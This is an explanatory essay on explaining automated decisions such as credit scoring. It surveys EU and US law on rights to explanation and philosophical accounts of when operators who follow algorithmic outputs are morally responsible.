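| Developer | The model's inner workings, its training data, and the deployer's purpose | Finding faults and documenting the system |
| Regulator | The rule, error rates by group, and records of individual decisions | Finding patterns that no applicant could see, and checking that explanations are true |
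| Public | The system's goals, main rules and overall results, and who is responsible | Judging whether deployers should have this power |

One person can have several of these roles. A small lender's owner may build the scoring formula, choose the threshold and refuse the applicants. In a large bank, information can get lost between roles. If the bank's contract with a supplier entitles it only to scores, the bank cannot tell applicants why the model uses their data, so it has to demand that information before buying the system.

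### A notice for the refused applicant

The applicant with 550 points could receive a letter like this one. The dates, the default rate and the arrangements for appeal are invented.

> We have refused your loan application because you scored 550 points and we lend only to people who score at least 620. Our software calculated the score, and a loan officer decided to follow it. Everyone starts with 600 points. We added 80 for your income of 40,000 a year, then took off 90 because 30% of your income (12,000 a year) goes on debt payments, and 40 because you missed a credit card payment last March. Please check these facts and call us if one is wrong. We will correct it and score your application again. We use this rule because, in our experience, people with low incomes, high debt payments or a recent missed payment are less likely to repay. Before we set the limit at 620, we lent to people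 who scored less. Of every 100, 60 did not repay in full, and we could not tell in advance which 40 would. Other lenders can see for one year that you applied, but not that we refused. You can apply again at any time, but the result will be the same unless something changes. Asking for a smaller loan will not help, because the amount does not affect your score. Your missed payment stops counting next March. After that, you will qualify if you reduce your debt payments to 8,000 a year, or if your income rises to 48,000 and your debt payments stay the same. Before then, you would need an income of 60,000. We will keep to these figures for two years, even if we change our scoring. If you disagree with this decision, you can ask a senior officer, who has the power to reverse it, to look at your application. A free adviser who does not work for us can help you.

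The applicant can check the arithmetic. For example, once the missed payment stops counting, an income of 48,000 gives a score of 600 + 96 − 75 = 621. An applicant whose file contained another person's missed payment would see it in the second paragraph of their letter.

A bank that uses a large neural network could not list points in this way. It could still show applicants their data, explain why it uses each kind of data, and describe what happens next. It could also run altered versions of an application through the model and promise the applicant a loan if they make a change that led to approval. If the bank couldn't truthfully name even the main factors in a refusal, it would have to base the decision on something else. Buijsman, for example, proposes that an officer assess the applicant independently and use the model only for support.

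## What the law requires people to be told

No European or American law requires a bank to send a letter as complete as that one. Different laws require different parts of it, and some apply only when software makes the decision without meaningful human involvement.

### The General Data Protection Regulation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller is usually the deployer. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must give them certain information at the time. Article 14 covers data that the controller gets from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau. Under Article 15, people can ask for a copy of their data and for information about its use later, including after a decision.

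All three articles contain the same clause on automated decisions. The controller must tell the person that it makes such decisions, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the decisions' significance and "envisaged consequences" for that person. European regulators recommend concrete examples in their guidelines. For instance, an insurer that sets premiums by monitoring how people drive could show customers how dangerous driving would raise their premiums.

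The clause applies at least to the decisions that Article 22 restricts. These are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a website automatically refusing someone credit. A controller may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side, and contest the decision.

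Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but a recital is introductory text that helps courts interpret a law and is not binding by itself.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting this right in the binding text but had left it in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 usually apply before any decision has been made, so a controller can only describe the system in general terms. Article 15 uses the same words, which Wachter and colleagues interpreted the same way. On this reading, the bank would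 have to tell its applicant that it scores people on income, debts and missed payments, but not that this applicant lost 90 points for debts.

The timing argument is weaker for Article 15, because someone who uses that article after a refusal is asking about a decision that already exists.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that the right to an explanation would help much even if it existed. Most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, so a law that relies on them to do so may give them little protection in practice. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to have data erased and the duty to assess risky systems before using them.

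### When a score counts as a decision

Credit bureaus could once avoid Article 22 by arguing that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. Lenders often did not know how the bureaus calculated the scores, so an applicant could have nobody who both owed them an explanation and was able to give one.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed most of this gap in December 2023. The case concerned a loan applicant whom a bank had refused after receiving a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the bureau must then give the applicant information about the logic behind the score. The ruling does not apply if a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several, and an applicant has no easy way to find out how much weight the officer gave it.

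### The ten-euro phone contract

The dispute over explanation reached the Court in a case about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a woman, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to disclose no more than it had already given CK, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting".

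In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the firm. The firm disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK sued again.

This time a Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK should receive: the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The firm should also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the firm had sent CK showed a very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with a finding that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

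The Vienna court asked how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and its result. The Court reasoned mainly from the article's purpose. People have a right to contest automated decisions, and they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The wording also allowed this reading. The Dutch version of the GDPR refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information and the Spanish to significant information, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary.

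A controller must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Under this requirement, if the phone company had received a different profile from the one CK saw, she was entitled to see that profile and to learn why the two differed.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because a person can receive either and still not know what happened. A controller cannot excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain. The Vienna court had leaned towards the expert's list, which is closer to what an auditor would want. Under the Court's standard, the loan applicant's bank could probably comply by sending its short formula with a few sentences of commentary, but a bank that used a neural network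 could not comply by sending the network's weights.

The Court added that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, much like those Wachter and colleagues proposed. Such an explanation can leave a false entry undetected, but the GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their data and to have errors corrected. An applicant who uses both rights should be able to find the false entry and have it corrected.

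The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret. A company that claims a secret must instead give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The result should not be a refusal to provide any information. This resembles Kim and Routledge's trusted third party, except that the regulator or court also decides what to pass on.

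The judgment settled the main legal question against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, but it did little to answer Edwards and Veale. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that CK was owed an explanation and the Court's account of what that explanation should contain, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

Regulators can pursue cases that individuals would give up on. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. The authority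 investigated after 171 French drivers complained. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, so the fine is not final.

The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that no human took part in the deactivations, and that a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through the platform. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The larger fine covers both automation and information, so its size does not show that regulators care far more about automation.

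A human should have reviewed the deactivations first, said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Better information alone would not have made them lawful. A driver wrongly suspected of fraud needs to know which trips raised the suspicion, but also needs someone with the power to restore the account.

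### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some decisions that the GDPR leaves out. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

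Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, since Recital 171 (reproduced by Springlex) refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. An applicant whose loan officer could have overruled the score might therefore have a claim under Article 86 but not under Article 22 of the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and argues in its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

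Three other articles concern the people who use or oversee high-risk systems. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems clear enough for deployers to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

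None of these three articles applies to credit scoring or recruitment in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also weakened Article 4, which was already in force and required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

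It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus did not amend or postpone it, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places it among the Act's remedies, outside the postponed chapter. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that duties the Omnibus does not address keep their old dates, which for Article 86 was 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. A bank could argue that its credit model will not be high-risk in law until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that legislators who wanted to delay it would have done so.

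When the postponed chapter takes effect, the Act will apply to developers and deployers of systems already in use only if the design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid these duties indefinitely. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

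For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a European applicant's request. It may change too, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

### American credit notices

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but people refused credit have had a right to know why since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant how to obtain them, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score.

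The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. According to the official commentary on the rules, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence", for example, without saying the residence was too short. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy and dispute errors.

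The loan applicant might therefore receive a notice listing "debt payments relative to income" and "recent missed payment". Someone who had never missed a payment would know that something was wrong. But an applicant with accurate records would not learn how far their debts had to fall, or that the missed payment would soon stop counting. The American notice reaches more people than the GDPR's explanation because it also covers human decisions, but it gives them less information.

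### Teachers and defendants

When an American government uses an algorithm, the constitutional guarantee of due process may give people a right to information. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its calculations secret. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' union to take its due process claim to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The court did not order SAS to reveal its software, since the district could protect teachers by not dismissing them on the basis of scores calculated in secret. The district later agreed in a settlement to stop using scores that teachers could not verify.

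The court rejected a separate claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to use. The Constitution allows governments to use fairly imprecise measures, so the teachers were entitled to check the calculation but not to a good reason for relying on it.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret method, but in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the score had not determined the outcome.

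The court did require that judges who receive such reports be warned that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority defendants unfairly. These warnings give judges grounds for caution, but not the size or direction of any error in the case at hand. Loomis could have spotted a false entry in his file, but not an unreasonable weight in the scoring method. The Houston teachers faced a similar obstacle. The main difference is that the Wisconsin court believed the judge had other sufficient reasons for the sentence.

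### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). This is much broader than the GDPR's rule, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

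Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law shifts towards transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, a news aggregator's summary, also lists plain-language explanations and a right to correct data. The state's attorney general has until 1 January to adopt rules on disclosure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, and these rules will partly determine how much an explanation must contain.

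Colorado also dropped the old law's requirements for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. This saves deployers work, but a company that has never examined its own system may have little to put in an explanation.

### The missing reasons

The table compares these laws with the three parts of the information requirement.

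| Law | Right to know | Justification | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, mainly for fully automated decisions | Principles applied, but not why they are sound | Yes, but the 2025 judgment did not rule on this part |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, though perhaps not until December 2027 | Main elements of the decision | Not mentioned |
| US credit notices | Yes, for all refusals | Main factors only | How to dispute errors, but not how to qualify |
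| US due process | Against governments, and only sometimes | Very little | No |
| Colorado | Yes, from January 2027 | Depends partly on rules due by January 2027 | Depends partly on rules due by January 2027 |

Disclosure requirements most often omit the reason for having a rule. The GDPR requires a controller to state its purpose in using someone's data, but a purpose such as "assessing creditworthiness" does not explain why a particular factor should count. Legislators mostly leave that question to other laws, such as those against discrimination, and to the regulators who enforce them.

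The bank that deducts 40 points from applicants without its sister company's life insurance could meet its duty under the GDPR by accurately describing the deduction. It could meet its duty under American credit law by listing "no life insurance policy" among its reasons. Either disclosure might make an applicant suspicious, which is an advantage of requiring the bank to disclose the true factors. But the bank would not have to admit that it made the deduction to sell insurance, and the applicant would need a regulator or a lawyer to establish that.

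## What a person must know to be morally responsible

A loan officer who turns down a reliable applicant because of a biased score treats that applicant unfairly, even if the bank's letter satisfies every disclosure law. But the officer may not be to blame if they didn't know the score was biased, because ignorance is often a good excuse.

### Control and knowledge

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes a neighbour through an unlucky combination of circumstances that nobody could foresee. The person caused the harm but is not directly responsible for it. Likewise, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn would excuse someone who puts sugar in the tea without knowing that it contains arsenic.

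Aristotle held that people do not act voluntarily when someone forces them or when they do not know what they are doing. Philosophers now usually treat freedom and knowledge as two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition concerns whether a person acted freely, and the epistemic condition concerns what they knew or could have known. Suppose a bank uses a biased algorithmic score. An officer who knows about the bias but is forbidden to overrule the score lacks control, while one who may overrule it but does not suspect the bias lacks knowledge. Some philosophers count awareness as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

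### Kinds of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "responsible", mostly following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. When a bank unfairly refuses an applicant, its software is causally responsible if the score it produced helped to bring about the refusal. The bank officer has role responsibilities, such as reading each applicant's file. The bank may have legal liability, since courts can make employers pay for wrongs their employees commit, and some offences require no guilty knowledge. Moral responsibility is different from these three. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation for suggesting that people are always ethically responsible for AI-based decisions in line with their role. A system can cause harm even when everyone involved did their job properly.

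Moral responsibility also comes in more than one form. An act is attributable to a person if it is truly their own and reflects on them. A person is answerable for an act if others can fairly ask for their reasons. They are accountable if others can fairly blame them, for example by resenting what they did or demanding an apology. The applicant can ask why the officer followed the score, and "I had good grounds to think it was accurate" may be a satisfactory answer. The officer would then be answerable for the refusal but not blameworthy. Most of the debate about what a person must know to be morally responsible concerns blame.

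### What the knowledge has to be about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John may need to be aware of four things: that he is starting the treadmill, that Mary may get hurt, that this makes his action wrong, and that he could leave the button alone. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he is unaware of the first three.

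The officer knows that they are refusing a loan, that the applicant will go without the money, and that they could overrule the score, but not that they are refusing someone because of a bias. Baum and colleagues point out that people are responsible for an action under a particular description. Their example is a hiring manager who may be responsible for rejecting an applicant but not for discriminating against her. Similarly, the loan officer could be responsible for refusing the loan but not for discriminating against the applicant.

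Philosophers disagree about the details of each item. Some think John must have foreseen a broken arm, while others think it is enough that he foresaw somebody might get hurt. Some think he must believe his action is wrong, while others think he only needs to know the facts that make it wrong, such as that it will injure Mary. Neil Levy thinks a person must believe they have an alternative. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, because someone who acts out of revenge and would have done the same anyway seems blameworthy even if they believe they could not have avoided it.

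### Conscious, stored and available knowledge

A person can be blameworthy without having knowledge in the strict sense. Gideon Rosen describes a man named Dorfman who kills his wife with arsenic he bought from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he didn't know that the powder was arsenic. But he believed it was, and that seems to be enough to blame him.

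It is harder to say whether the belief must be conscious. Michael Zimmerman argues that it generally must, because a belief that is not in a person's mind cannot be part of their reasons for acting. But people often act on beliefs they are not thinking about. Someone may walk to the park thinking only about taking a break, yet choose the park partly because they believe it is pleasant. Requiring conscious belief would also excuse a babysitter who is told about a child's allergy, forgets it, and serves the wrong food. Worse, it would let people escape blame by not thinking about what they are doing.

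A still weaker requirement is that the person could have become aware of the relevant fact. For example, an officer may never have formed a belief about bias, conscious or stored, even though the evidence was in the files on their desk.

### Culpable ignorance and tracing

Ignorance is culpable when a person is to blame for it, and most philosophers think culpable ignorance does not fully excuse wrongdoing. Aristotle did not excuse people for ignorance of laws they ought to know and could easily learn.

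Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, distinguishes what people could know from what they have a duty to know. If Ed wanders onto private land while walking in the woods because he carelessly missed clear signs, he is to blame for trespassing. If there were no signs, he is not to blame, even though he could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office. He has an excuse even if, unknown to him, someone has put a map of the boundaries in his backpack, where he could easily have found it. But an expert who takes on a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something very hard to find out. A loan officer is somewhere between the walker and the expert. Officers need not be able to audit a neural network, but applicants can expect more of them than of a passer-by.

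Tracing means blaming someone for an act done in ignorance because of an earlier failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a teacher who doesn't prepare for class and then gives a student a wrong answer. The teacher could not have predicted the question but could have predicted misleading the class somehow, and many philosophers consider that enough for blame.

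Tracing is harder when the earlier choice was made long ago. Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, a schoolboy who makes himself into a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. Years later, Jeff is cruel to employees while laying them off. Vargas thinks people would naturally blame Jeff, although as a boy he could not reasonably have foreseen the layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff could have foreseen treating some people badly.

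### The regress argument

If ignorance excuses unless it is culpable, very few people may turn out to be blameworthy. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs an argument to this effect that Rosen published in 2004. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for a wrong act either directly or because they are responsible for something earlier that led to it.
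2. They are directly responsible only if they knew, when they acted, that they should not do it.
3. If they acted from ignorance, they are therefore responsible only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
4. They are to blame for being ignorant only if they are responsible for an earlier failure that caused it, such as not reading a file.
5. They are directly responsible for that failure only if they knew at the time that they should not fail in this way. If they did not know, one has to look for a still earlier failure.
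6. So every blameworthy act is either a knowing wrong or the result of one.
7. Nobody can tell with confidence whether a knowing wrong has occurred.
8. So nobody can confidently blame anyone.

The fourth step assumes that people cannot simply choose what to believe, so they can control their ignorance only through what they do. Suppose a doctor orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because she did not double-check the patient's chart. If the thought of checking never occurred to her, and she had never had such a lapse before, Rosen would excuse her. But suppose she knew she was forgetful and knew she ought to have a colleague check her orders, but was too embarrassed to ask. Then the search ends with a wrong she committed knowingly, and she is to blame for the transfusion.

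Rosen applies the argument to ignorance of morality too. In one of his examples, an American father in 1952 pays for his sons but not his daughters to go to college, because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is normal. Rosen considers this unfair to the daughters but doubts that the father is to blame, since he would have needed extraordinary insight to see the problem. A woman who steals a family's taxi in the rain may also be morally ignorant, even though she knows she has no right to it, because she mistakenly thinks that other people's rights matter less than her own convenience.

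According to a book review excerpted by Philosophy News, Zimmerman also thinks that all blame must go back to a knowing wrong, a view he calls "pretty radical". Harman (2011) explains in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* that, on this view, someone who sees no reason to act differently is blameworthy only because of something they did earlier against their own judgment.

### Replies that keep tracing

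FitzPatrick rejects the seventh step because people often know that they are acting against their own judgment. Someone with high cholesterol who eats a third helping of ice cream in a week may feel guilty while eating it. People also confess, or take care to hide what they are doing. This is a good reply to Rosen's claim that nobody can ever tell whether someone is acting against their own judgment, but the sixth step would still excuse a great many people if, as Zimmerman and Levy believe, people rarely do wrong knowingly.

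Other replies weaken the second step. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can be blameworthy if they know they might be doing something seriously wrong and go ahead without a strong reason. Philip Robichaud argues that it is enough to have a fairly good reason to act differently. A driver who thinks it would be good to check the brake lights, but doesn't think they have to, can be to blame if the lights fail and someone dies. Levy objects that when a person's reasons do not settle what to do, their choice depends partly on chance.

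FitzPatrick's own view changes the fifth step. He holds that ignorance is culpable if a person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, and failed to do so either knowingly or through a vice such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity. Mr. Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, thinks his treatment of poor families is merely aggressive business. He has never acted against his own judgment, but he has heard plenty of criticism and dismissed it out of arrogance. Levy objects that Potter, from his own point of view, has no reason to listen to people he considers fools. But Potter would never trust a single self-interested adviser about the stock market, so he does know why people should test their opinions. It seems fair to expect him to test his opinions about the poor too.

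### Ill will and indifference

Quality-of-will views base moral responsibility on what an act shows about a person's regard for others. Ignorance excuses a person when, because of it, their act shows no ill will or indifference. Matthew Talbert imagines that plants can suffer. Someone who stepped on one without knowing this would show no disregard for it. Someone who knew but thought the suffering didn't matter would be blameworthy, even if they sincerely believed they were doing nothing wrong.

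Supporters of these views therefore reject Rosen's second and third steps, at least for ignorance of morality. They mostly agree that ignorance of facts excuses people, but Angela Smith argues that it can reveal indifference, as when someone forgets a close friend's birthday. Talbert doubts that forgetting usually shows much about what a person values.

Critics object that it is unfair to blame people who could not reasonably have been expected to know better. Talbert replies that it is not unfair to resent someone who knowingly and deliberately hurts you, whatever their upbringing. This reply is plausible if blame means resentment, but less so if it means punishment.

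### What a person could have noticed

Some people seem blameworthy even though they didn't know they were doing wrong and showed no ill will. In an example by George Sher, Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she picks up her children from school. An unexpected dispute there keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She loves the dog, and leaving it for a few minutes was not wrong.

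On capacity views, Alessandra is to blame because she could and should have remembered her dog. She has a normal memory, nothing prevented her from using it, and owners ought to keep their dogs in mind. Supporters of these views reject the second step completely because they think people can be directly responsible for something they were not aware of.

Levy objects that remembering is not something people choose to do. If Alessandra's memory fails her, it is bad luck, and others can't reasonably expect her to have better luck. It is also unclear how to tell whether someone could have remembered. Past successes are some evidence, but a person may have lost the ability since, and it is uncertain which past situations are similar enough. Fernando Rudy-Hiller, who once defended a capacity view that didn't require awareness, now thinks that to be responsible, a person must at least have been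 aware that they might forget or overlook something.

### The officer and the biased score

Suppose the bank's model gives applicants born abroad lower scores than equally reliable applicants born in the country. The officer may overrule the score but follows it, and refuses someone who would have repaid. How the officer came to follow it could vary:

- The bank had tested the model and found no bias, and the officer saw nothing suspicious.
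- The officer skipped a training session on the model's faults, knowing that this was wrong and could lead to unfair refusals.
- The officer's files showed that the model kept scoring reliable foreign-born applicants too low, but the officer was busy and did not notice, despite caring about fairness.
- A colleague said that the model seemed unfair to foreigners. The officer did not look into it, because they did not care how the bank treated foreigners and saw nothing wrong with that.

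| Case | Blame requires a knowing wrong | Quality-of-will views | Capacity views |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Skipped training | To blame | To blame | To blame |
| Missed the pattern | Not to blame | Probably not to blame | To blame |
| Ignored a colleague | Not to blame | To blame | Probably to blame |

The views agree about the first two officers, although Zimmerman might blame the one who skipped training for that alone. That officer foresaw unfair refusals in general, but not this particular refusal. FitzPatrick would blame the officer who ignored a colleague, but would blame the one who missed the pattern only if the cause was a vice such as laziness.

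A person can also be blameworthy on a quality-of-will view but excused on a capacity view. Suppose an officer knows that the model marks down foreigners but grew up in a place where nobody questioned such treatment. Talbert could blame this officer for disregarding the applicants' interests. On a capacity view, the officer has an excuse if they had no real chance to learn better.

Rosen's view is hardest to accept in the case of the officer who ignored a colleague. Under it, this officer is not to blame because they cared too little to see anything wrong, while a more conscientious officer who felt they ought to check but was too tired would be to blame. Rosen could still blame an officer who avoided the subject to have an excuse later, because that officer would knowingly be doing wrong. Whether the officer who missed the pattern is to blame depends on how visible it was. It is reasonable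 to expect an officer to notice twenty strange refusals in a month, but not two in a year.

These views may concern different kinds of blame. Zimmerman has since said that the requirement of a knowing wrong was meant for blame that justifies punishment. A bank could then have good reason to criticise an officer who missed an obvious pattern, but not to punish them as if they had discriminated on purpose.

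An officer who is not to blame must still act once they learn of the bias. Rosen thinks the father in 1952 has an excuse but should later apologise to his daughters and make amends if he can. Similarly, the officer should reopen the application and warn the bank. If the officer keeps following the score as before, they can no longer claim ignorance as an excuse.

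## How much someone acting on an output must understand

An officer who knows that a score is biased has no excuse for following it, but few operators ever learn anything so definite. Most have a score, a rough idea of what it means, and some reason to trust its supplier. Philosophers disagree about how much more they need to understand.

On the most demanding view, operators must know how the model works inside. This would disqualify almost every loan officer and doctor, and it might not help them much, since a person can trace every unit in a small network and still not know what rule it follows. A more modest view is that they must know the reasons for the particular output, such as the applicant losing 90 points for debts. Others think it is enough to know how reliable the system is and where it tends to fail. On the least demanding view, operators need only know that they can't tell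 whether the output is right. Even that is useful, because an officer who knows this can ask for help, refuse to act, or take the risk and accept responsibility for it.

### Herbert and April

Baum and colleagues argue that operators usually need the reasons for an output. In their example, a hiring manager named Herbert makes the final decision about applicants his company's software has ranked. One applicant, April, is a Black woman.

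On this argument, the epistemic condition applies to each description of what Herbert does. Suppose the software ranks April low because it is biased against Black women. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the software, so Herbert has good grounds to think it is fair, and he rejects her. He knows he is rejecting April, but nothing available to him shows that he is discriminating against her. He is therefore not responsible for discriminating, nor is he to blame for his ignorance.

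Now suppose the software lists its reasons. If they include April's race and gender, Herbert knows that following the ranking would mean discriminating on those grounds. If they include her college, hobbies and postcode, he may recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and he can then check how the software ranks similar candidates. He may never be certain, but he is in a position to know that following the recommendation could well be discriminatory.

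Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and puts April among the best three, but the software does not. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language, and work experience abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to hire her. The software may have a bug or a bias, but it may also have detected that people with exactly this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. In that case, Herbert's reasons for hiring April count against her.

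Herbert cannot tell which of these is true, so Baum and colleagues conclude that his choice is arbitrary either way. He can't even pursue his own goals competently. If he secretly wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know whether to keep April or drop her. He therefore doesn't know enough about what he is doing to be responsible for it.

This leaves the company with a dilemma. A recommendation that matches Herbert's own judgment is pointless because it changes nothing. If it differs and the software gives no reasons, Herbert can't bear the responsibility he is there to bear. Baum and colleagues conclude that the software should give him its reasons, meaning the information it relied on, not a plausible story made up afterwards.

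### Where the argument is weakest

The claim about discrimination is convincing, but Baum and colleagues accept that an explanation helps only an operator who can interpret it. If Herbert has never heard that software can discriminate through postcodes, seeing a postcode on the list will not make him suspicious, and the fault may lie with whoever failed to train him.

The claim that Herbert's choice is arbitrary is less secure. Suppose he and the software each judge whether applicants belong on the shortlist, and their errors are independent. If the software is right 90% of the time and Herbert 80%, the software is right in about 69% of their disagreements, so following it would be a reasonable policy. Baum and colleagues concede that track records can help in this way, but reply that the two records may be equally good and that it is hard to establish a record for a task like finding the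 best applicant.

The reply is strong for hiring, because the company never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. It is weaker for a medical scan, where a later biopsy often shows who was right.

Agreement between Herbert and the software is useful even when it does not change his decision. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). Herbert can approve those cases quickly and spend his time on the others. The benefit shrinks if he shares the software's biases or looks at its ranking before forming a view, because their errors are then no longer independent.

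Herbert can also settle a disagreement without learning why the software produced its output. He could interview April, call her former employer or ask a colleague to read her application. Knowing the reasons would make his inquiry shorter and better. For example, if he learned that the software had predicted she would leave soon, he would know which question to ask her.

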